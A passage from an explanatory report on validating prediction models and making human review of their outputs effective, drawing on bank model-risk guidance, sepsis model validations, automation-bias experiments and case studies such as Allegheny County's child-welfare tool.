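| Banks covered | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mostly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new guidance changes the definition of effective challenge less than the advice on how to organise it. It still includes independence among the conditions and mentions conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, shows that the new text drops the detail on reporting lines, pay and the explicit authority to challenge developers, as well as the passages on overrides and checking computer code.

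The main argument for a separate validation team is about incentives. A reviewer who reports to the head of lending may hesitate to fail a model on which this year's lending targets depend, and may not notice the hesitation. Separation is also easy to check. A supervisor can see from an organisation chart who reports to whom, but needs time and expertise to judge whether a 90-page validation report is rigorous. For similar reasons, NIST advises keeping the people who build and use a model apart from those who test it.

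The case for the new approach is that separation can be expensive and still achieve little. A bank can set up an independent team that approves models it doesn't understand. A small bank may have only two people who understand its credit model, and keeping one of them out of the review would make the review worse. The 2011 guidance partly allowed for this. It said that independence was "not an end in itself" and should be judged by actions and outcomes, and it let developers do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it.

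Banks nevertheless complained that examiners applied the old text more rigidly than its writers intended, especially at small banks. Even before the replacement, the OCC had told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate every model each year, according to its bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026). American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion piece, credits the new text with recognising that not using models also has drawbacks.

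Neither text offers data comparing banks that have separate validation teams with banks that don't. The 2026 principle is right in theory, because a rigorous review by a colleague is worth more than a careless one by a stranger. But rigour is harder to see from outside than a reporting line, and a bank with a weak review has every reason to call it rigorous. Where outsiders can't judge the quality of the work, organisational separation seems worth keeping as a rough safeguard. (Many organisations build it into a "three lines" model of business units, risk controllers and internal auditors.)

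The new text also states that regulators will not criticise banks for failing to follow it. They can still act against a bank if its poor management of models breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice, so a bank that skips validation still takes a risk.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions in other software, because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. It still covers other kinds of AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has acknowledged that the guidance covers only traditional models and basic AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). In April the regulators announced plans to ask for information on banks' use of AI. By June examiners were already questioning banks about their AI suppliers, human oversight and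 "kill switches", people familiar with the examinations said in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

The OCC (2026) filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "Super Intelligence", the US administration's current term. The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication, so a simple program that can move money may need more scrutiny than an advanced one that drafts memos. Uses with higher consequences may warrant "more independent validation". This restores some support for independent validation of the newest systems, although the framework creates no new requirements, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out.

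### Why a test done elsewhere is not enough

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using Epic's first sepsis model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The study was retrospective and covered stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

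The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, "substantially worse" than its developer had reported, in the words of the study's summary. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, reports that the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were right.

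One of the researchers explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had calculated correctly but had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently from the researchers. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers thought were too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients. The flood director has the same problem when a model predicts high rivers but the director cares about flooded houses. A hospital that asked Epic only for the model's accuracy figure would not have learned what the model was accurate at predicting.

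*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several outside tests. The Michigan result therefore did not establish how well the model would perform at other hospitals either.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 patient encounters, using scores the model had produced in live use. Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. This time the developer's figures held up fairly well, and the new version beat the old one at all four systems. But the systems still differed a good deal:

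| Health system | AUC | Sepsis among patients analysed | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, because many of its septic patients score below that. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. A buyer who compared the two by AUC alone would have wrongly expected MetroHealth's alerts to be correct more often, which is what matters most to a nurse answering them.

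Some of the differences had to do with the patients. The model seemed to do better where more people arrived with sepsis already developing, and worse at specialist centres, where sepsis more often begins during a long and complicated stay. Others had to do with how the hospital worked. The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before they had one, about 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Michigan could not have learned how quickly its own laboratory returned blood counts from a test of the software at Emory.

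The way researchers count cases can also make a model look better than it is. The table treats a whole hospital visit as one case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues also counted individual scores and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours. By that measure, staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one true case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the number considerably, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

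The study's definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which could make the model look more accurate than it was. This problem is hard to avoid once a model is in use. The researchers found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch, which is some reassurance. Testing both versions without showing anyone the alerts would have been better, but the hospitals already depended on the model for patient care. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

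This work required skilled people. The researchers came mainly from medical schools and large health systems, some with their own informatics centres. Two of them, Currey and Tarabichi, had published a separate validation in emergency care in 2025. A small hospital may have nobody comparable. The team writes, citing a 2025 study of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues, that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them internally. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

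A good result at four varied health systems gives a fifth a reason to try a prediction model, so the title of one paper cited by Wong, Currey and colleagues, "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model", goes a little far. But the fifth system still has to choose its own threshold and count the cases the model misses there.

### How much one flood season can establish

A small institution that tests locally may have too few cases. The flood model caught 18 of 20 floods, and an exact calculation gives a 95% interval for its sensitivity of roughly 68% to 99%. It could therefore be missing about one flood in three, or hardly any. A model that catches only 75% of floods on average would still catch at least 18 out of 20 in about one season in eleven. So the season's result is encouraging, but it can't establish that the model is reliable.

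The same season gives a much more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate, with an interval of roughly 4% to 7%, because it had 980 dry district-days. The region therefore knows fairly well how often the model will warn people unnecessarily, but much less about how often it will fail to warn them.

The region would need about 140 floods to estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points. At 20 floods a season, that would take seven years. By then the modellers will probably have changed the model, so the early results will apply to a version the region no longer uses. Seven similar regions could reach 140 floods in one season by pooling their results.

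But pooling can hide a bad site. Suppose the model catches 126 of 140 floods across the seven regions, or 90%. It might have caught 114 of 120 (95%) in six of them and only 12 of 20 (60%) in the seventh. If it really caught 90% of floods in the seventh region, a result that poor would come up by chance less than once in a thousand seasons. Officials there would see the pooled figure and feel reassured when they ought to stop relying on the model. So the regions should pool their counts but also keep each region's figures separately.

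For each region and each version of the model, the pool needs the number of floods, the number of dry district-days, and how many of each the model flagged. It also needs a short description of every missed flood, since a single region may see a dam release only once in ten years and learn little from that one case. All the regions also have to define a flood the same way, because their figures can't be meaningfully added together if one counts any wet street and another counts only water in houses.

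The detailed records can stay where they are. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran their analysis separately at each health system and pooled only the results, so no patient data left any site. Each flood region could likewise keep its gauge logs and lists of flooded homes, and send the counts to a central body. That body probably should not be the modellers, who have a stake in the total. It should also be able to check a sample of the local records, because a region can improve its figures by recording a missed flood as "standing water".

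### Systems bought from a supplier

Many institutions buy their models, and the supplier may refuse to show them the code or the training data. US bank regulators recognised this in 2011 and 2026 but did not accept it as a reason to skip validation. In 2011 they told banks to ask the supplier for test results, known limitations and evidence of how it developed the product, and then to validate their own use of the product on their own outcomes. Where the code was closed, they suggested relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking.

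Sensitivity analysis means changing an input slightly and seeing what happens to the output. A tester could rerun the flood model on yesterday's data with the upstream gauge reading raised by ten centimetres. The score should normally rise a little. If it falls, or jumps from 0.2 to 0.9, the supplier should explain why. Benchmarking compares the model with an alternative, which can be very simple. If a rule such as "flag the district whenever the upstream gauge passes three metres" would have caught 17 of the 20 floods with fewer false flags, the region might reasonably question whether the model is worth its price. Agreement with the benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may fail in the same storm.

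Closed code hinders a review of conceptual soundness more than it hinders outcomes analysis. Epic's model is proprietary, yet outside researchers could test both versions by comparing the scores with patients' records. But a reviewer who doesn't know that antibiotics are an input can't ask why the model uses them. A buyer that can't get the code should therefore at least insist on a list of inputs, the exact definition of the event the model predicts and a description of the data behind the model. Few suppliers could argue that disclosing these would give away the whole product.

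Updates are a harder problem, because if the supplier changes the flood model in August, the result of 18 floods out of 20 applies only to the old version. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC's November framework recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if updates change it or its outputs vary from one run to the next. The National Law Review's account suggests contract terms that would help, including notice of material changes, incident reports and audit rights.

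Once the region knows about an update, it can run last season's data through the new version and compare both versions' flags with the floods that occurred. The 2011 guidance recommended such parallel tests whenever a bank adjusted a model. The test takes little work if the region has kept the inputs as well as the results. However, the supplier may have used the same season's floods to improve the new version, and a better score would then be weak evidence of improvement. The contract should require the supplier to disclose which seasons it used, and the region should keep the old version running until the new one has been tested on some floods that its developers had not seen.

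## Checking individual outputs

A flood model that passes every test will still make mistakes. Last season it raised 49 false flags and missed 2 floods, and the director cannot tell from its validation record whether today's flag is false. Many institutions therefore also have a reviewer check individual outputs, which only helps if the reviewer notices when an output is wrong. Experiments suggest that people often miss such errors, though less often in some settings than in others.

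### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output. For example, a river officer might pass on a false flag without checking it. Automation bias can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

Omissions are especially hard to prevent. The 2 missed floods were among 933 unflagged district-days, so an officer who checked all 933 would find a flood about once every 467 checks.

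People also struggle to stay alert for something that rarely happens. The EDPS describes this decline in vigilance as well documented among people who supervise automated systems, so making a model more accurate may make its reviewers less attentive. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that companies install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator can't follow the system's calculations in real time, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

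A heavy workload makes it harder to check individual outputs properly. A clerk who reviews 500 outputs in an eight-hour shift has less than 58 seconds for each, with no breaks. An hour for lunch and interruptions cuts this to about 50 seconds. If 20 of the cases are difficult and take ten minutes each, the clerk has less than half a minute for each of the other 480. In that time, the clerk has to open the file, read it, form a view and compare it with the output.

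In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was about how people experience the work, so it doesn't show how many grading errors they missed.

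### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups' average performance in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

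The combination of a person and an AI beat both when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment described in the meta-analysis, the AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, and the combination was 69% accurate. When the task was to identify birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as in a case check.

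Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). Combinations tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

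AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for this update. The authors checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some figures may be wrong. The finding about dividing the work is also exploratory. But the main pattern has now appeared in two largely separate sets of studies, which makes it more credible.

A reviewer can lower accuracy because they can change correct outputs as well as wrong ones. If *a* is the share of outputs that are correct, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, then

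accuracy after review = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *w*.

Suppose that 475 of the 500 outputs the clerk reviews are correct. The clerk fixes 10 of the 25 wrong ones (40%) but spoils 14 of the correct ones (3%), so the number of correct outputs falls from 475 to 471. At this level of accuracy, a reviewer has to be 19 times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a correct one to keep that number from falling, and the ratio rises as the model becomes more accurate.

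This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. A reviewer who prevents one wrongful arrest and causes a few needless delays may be worth having, even if total accuracy falls.

### Experiments in medicine

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides some of the clearest evidence of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard category, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

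| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't predict what would happen in a hospital, because the researchers made up the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong. Still, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so the readers had far more chances to become suspicious than they would with a good tool.

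Another experiment, with 223 health professionals, had similar results. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

A person can also spot the right answer and still follow the wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, radiology residents read breast images alongside AI estimates of risk, some of them wrong. When residents classified a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. They combined a wrong classification with the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. A hospital that audited only the classifications would have missed much of the harm.

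Doctors may rely on AI less in ordinary practice than in these simulations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which some doctors received material from a chatbot before the consultation. A classifier did little better than chance at telling these doctors' notes from those of doctors who had worked without the material, and the groups did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed if the chatbot had been wrong.

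### Hiring, lending and public administration

Reviewers in hiring and lending have to check outputs for unfairness as well as inaccuracy. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an online experiment from the summer of 2023 that tested whether reviewers can do this. In the experiment, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some worked alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

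The researchers warned participants who used the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These participants still followed its advice as readily as others followed advice from the fair AI, and their choices shifted towards men and Germans.

Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, though, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The experiment paid them according to how their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants tended to distrust the AI and to override it in favour of their own preferences. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

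Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found more encouraging results in real recruiting. They analysed 58,765 candidate searches made at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, a recruiter could look at the AI's suggested candidates before searching the CV database, or ignore the suggestions and search alone. The recruiters' own lists were more balanced between men and women than the AI's, but the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves.

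The recruiters chose when to use the AI, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed, so the two groups of jobs may have differed in other ways. Jobindex also doesn't know who was hired. But the result fits the meta-analysis's finding about dividing the work, because these recruiters added their own candidates instead of only approving or rejecting the AI's list.

The EDPS gives several examples from public administration, all of them audits or case histories rather than experiments. One audit found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure alone can't establish that officers accepted recommendations without checking them, because even perfect reviewers would agree 95% of the time with a system that was right 95% of the time. An auditor would need to know whether the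 5% of recommendations that officers rejected were the wrong ones.

In hiring, people may disagree about which outputs are wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether an employer's reviewer would have to accept the AI supplier's interpretation of fairness, and notes that views of the correct outcome can change over time. It is hard to show that the AI unduly influenced a reviewer if nobody can say what an unbiased one would have decided. The paper considers expert testimony the only workable proof for now, which is a problem for any rule that requires tests for automation bias, as a draft European clause does.

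### Checks that could not have found the error

A reviewer can work hard and still miss an error by checking the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks each with an AI agent that wrote the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two, and passed the test but contained a hidden defect in two. The researchers had warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

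Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. Few of the failures came from a lack of extra checks, since participants did at least one check beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 tasks. But in 23 tasks these checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 5 others, participants tested for a plausible problem unrelated to the defect. In 5 more, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

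One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The reviewer had to think of refunds before they could run a useful check.

Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they left the defect in place. So an institution learns very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

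People took 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking works better. Both averages are far longer than the 58 seconds the clerk took.

The tasks were short and artificial, but experienced programmers take similar shortcuts at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used AI agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. Because the agents' code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

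A river officer could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the model flags a district at 8 a.m. because of heavy rain upstream. The officer goes to the bridge, sees that the river is low and reports a false alarm. The officer made an effort to check, but a low river at 8 a.m. is weak evidence about water that will not arrive until the afternoon.

### Whether oversight policies protect people

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) summarises Ben Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they called for limits on fully automated decisions and stressed the need for human discretion. The evidence suggests that people often accept wrong outputs and override correct ones, so these policies, which assume that a person will catch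 the system's mistakes, may not protect anyone. They also make flawed systems seem legitimate, because an agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews it. Green therefore wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when they didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recounts that many processed them without proper review, because performance targets favoured volume over accuracy. Anyone who heard that staff reviewed the notices would have trusted the notices more than they should have. The EDPS also warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect reviewers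 to catch its errors.

Sterz and colleagues acknowledge these problems but argue that oversight can work if the person doing it meets four conditions.

| Condition | What the person needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | The stop button doesn't work |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | The programmer never thinks of testing refunds |
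| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | The clerk can't concentrate on 500 outputs |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | The official is trying to meet a target for debt notices |

On this account, a person's oversight is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. The first three together make the person morally responsible for what happens. The person's knowledge needn't be perfect, only good enough for the task.

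The conditions help explain why oversight fails, including why a better stop button won't help an official whose manager rewards speed. But they are hard to apply in advance. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment could reject any suggestion, knew how to read the images and presumably wanted to get them right, yet when the suggestion was wrong, most of their readings were wrong too. Automation bias may have interfered with their knowledge or self-control, but if every failure counts as proof that some condition was missing, a hospital can't use the conditions to predict whether its radiologists will catch errors.

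The hospital would have to test that, as Green asks. His argument is strongest as a demand for evidence and weaker if read as a claim that oversight never works, because reviewers have sometimes improved on a system. The Danish recruiters seem to have done so, and child-welfare workers did when they overrode faulty risk scores. An institution that wants to rely on case checks should therefore have to show that its own reviewers catch errors with the time and information they will normally have.

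### Ways to improve checking

**Warnings and training.** The simplest measure is to tell reviewers that the system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified images of fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warnings reduced the AI's influence on them. Letting people experience failures during training can also reduce automation bias, according to research the EDPS cites. Both measures are cheap, but warnings are not always enough. The professionals who used the discriminatory hiring and lending AI had been told about its bias, but they still followed it as readily as others followed the fair one.

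A reviewer can record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. This gives the institution a record of what the person thought independently, but the person can still defer to the AI afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents classified mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their answers. They sometimes changed a classification because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their level of confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

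Judging first also takes about as long as doing the work without AI, so it is impractical for the clerk with 500 outputs. It may not always give better results either, since the Danish recruiters produced their fairest lists when they saw the AI's suggestions first. A river officer could still judge first on the few decisions that matter most, by writing down what they know about the school's surroundings before opening the day's forecast.

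**Seeded errors.** Airport security software sometimes inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, then shows staff whether they spotted the threat. The EDPS recommends this technique, Threat Image Projection, to keep reviewers alert, but gives no trial results.

In the programming experiment, a visible failure may have made participants more alert only briefly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive because the second group had six people and the tasks differed in difficulty. Overall, participants did about equally well on hidden defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

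Seeded errors are more clearly useful for measuring how well reviewers catch mistakes. If a manager adds 25 wrong outputs to the clerk's day and the clerk catches 15, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 79%. After five days with the same result, the interval narrows to about 51% to 69%. Reviewing the extra outputs takes the clerk about 24 minutes a day. An auditor could use the catch rate to tell whether 95% agreement reflected a good system or an inattentive reviewer.

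The estimate applies only to errors like the seeded ones. In the programming experiment, the share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so a manager could make the same reviewers look good or bad by choosing different errors. Someone also has to remove the seeded outputs before anyone acts on them, so that a fictional flood flag doesn't lead the director to evacuate a school.

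**Sampling by risk.** If the clerk reviewed only 100 of the 500 outputs, they could spend nearly five minutes on each. Suppose 15 of the 25 wrong outputs are among the 100 that look riskiest. A clerk who catches 80% of the errors they examine would find 12 by reviewing those 100, but only about 4 by reviewing 100 at random. The clerk should still review some of the other 400 at random, because otherwise nobody would discover if the risk ranking was wrong.

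In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) studied how to divide a limited number of human checks among tasks. Their benchmark rule makes the number of checks for each task proportional to √(*wA*/*c*), where *w* is the task's importance, *c* is the cost of one check and *A* is the variation in human answers that the AI's prediction leaves unexplained. If two tasks have the same importance and cost per check, one with four times as much unexplained variation should therefore get twice as many checks. *A* is unknown at the start, so the method estimates it as the results come in.

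To reach the same accuracy as dividing the checks evenly, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer checks in simulated data, but only up to 4.5% fewer in a real survey of 68 questions. The study measured the accuracy of overall estimates, such as the average answer to a survey question, so it doesn't show that the method would catch more individual mistakes.

Another approach is to have the system refer a case to a person when it can't narrow the possible answers to one. Sterz and colleagues describe a system that produces a set of possible answers, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the set contains the right one. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically. If it has several, a person chooses from them. In tests on certain tasks, this made the combined decisions more accurate.

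Reviewing only a sample of decisions leaves some people without any individual check. The EDPS points out that sampled decisions have often already taken effect when reviewers look at them, and that errors affecting a particular group can go unnoticed if few of its members are in the sample.

**Second readers.** Under the "four-eyes principle", two people review the same output, either independently or with the second reviewing the first's decision. The EDPS recommends both versions but reports no trials of either, and arithmetic suggests the benefit is smaller than it looks.

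Suppose that half of all errors are hard and half are easy, and that each reviewer catches 8% of the hard ones and 75% of the easy ones, the two extremes from the programming experiment. One reviewer would catch about 42% of all errors. A second independent reviewer would find the same errors hard, so the pair would catch only about 15% of the hard ones and 94% of the easy ones, or 55% overall. If every error were equally hard to spot, the pair would catch about 66%. The second reviewer would add even less if they could see that a colleague had already approved the output.

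The second reader can also be an AI that checks a person's work. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency medicine specialists looking for collapsed lungs improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with the AI's help. However, the paper warns that junior doctors may benefit most from correct alerts but also be harmed most by wrong ones.

**Reviewing aggregates.** Some errors cannot be detected from a single case. A recruiter may have a good reason to prefer one man to one woman, so only a comparison of many decisions can show whether the recruiter or the AI consistently favours men. Gaudeul and colleagues propose that organisations monitor both the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and the overrides, to detect bias from either source. They also want reviewers to learn how their decisions turned out, which few of the study's participants could do at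 work. The proposals came from interviews and workshops, and the researchers did not test whether these measures reduce discrimination.

The Danish study shows that reviewing many outputs together can reveal what individual checks can't. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender from its recruiters, so they couldn't tell from the screen whether a list was balanced. Kaya and Bogers could tell because they had more than two years of records. By then, recruiters had contacted over 1.3 million candidates, and fairer lists in the future would not help people whom the earlier lists had left out.

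## What local experts add and how disagreements are settled

A river officer can supply what a model has left out, as the Danish recruiters did when they added their own candidates to the AI's list. The flood model has no data on culverts, for example, but the officer may have seen a blocked one that morning.

But local knowledge improves a decision only if it includes information the model lacks and the officer's mistakes are at least partly independent of the model's. If both go wrong on the same days, the director gains nothing by asking the officer.

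### What a confirmation is worth

Last season 18 of the model's 67 flags were true and 49 were false. If officers checked every flag, confirming 95% of the true ones and rejecting 70% of the false ones, they would on average confirm about 17 true flags and 15 false ones. About 54% of confirmed flags would then be true, compared with about 27% of all flags and about 3% of rejected ones.

A district is still at risk of flooding after a flag is rejected. The chance is roughly 2%, which is the average across all district-days and the estimate the director would have without the model. That is about twelve times the chance on an unflagged day.

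After a flag, the odds of a flood are 18 to 49. An officer's confirmation multiplies those odds by about 3.2 (0.95 / 0.30), because officers confirm 95% of true flags and 30% of false ones.

An officer who always defers to the model confirms every flag, so the multiplier is 1 and a confirmed flag is still right 27% of the time. An officer who decided by coin toss would disagree with the model on half its flags and reject 9 true flags a season, but the multiplier would still be 1. Frequent disagreement therefore doesn't prove that an officer knows anything useful.

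Officers' checks can also add almost nothing if they rely on the same faulty data as the model. Suppose an upstream gauge reads too high and causes most of the false flags, and officers check each flag by looking up the same gauge. If they reject only 10% of the false flags, a confirmed flag is right about 28% of the time. Inspecting the water in person would be a better check. The 95% and 70% are invented, and a real region would have to measure its own officers' rates, just as it tests the model locally.

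### Call workers who noticed faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people who have their own information about a case notice when its score is wrong. In August 2016 the county's child-welfare hotline began using a tool that scored reports of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Call workers decided which reports to investigate. If the tool estimated a very high risk that a child would later be removed from home, it labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

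The fault fed the model wrong values, often zeros, so some scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but 57% of those labeled by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others.

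A recalculated score is still the model's estimate, so a worker who agreed with it was not necessarily right. The results of social workers' visits are better evidence. Among the families they visited in that score band, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

The workers had heard the calls and could open the county's records, which still showed a family's correct history when the model was receiving zeros, so they had information the fault didn't affect. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well. The study was retrospective, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered most.

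### When local discretion makes decisions worse

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city also had information that their algorithm did not use, but most used that information badly. The algorithm scored the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so lenient judges would not look inaccurate merely for releasing more people. No one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court assigned judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the results of more lenient judges.

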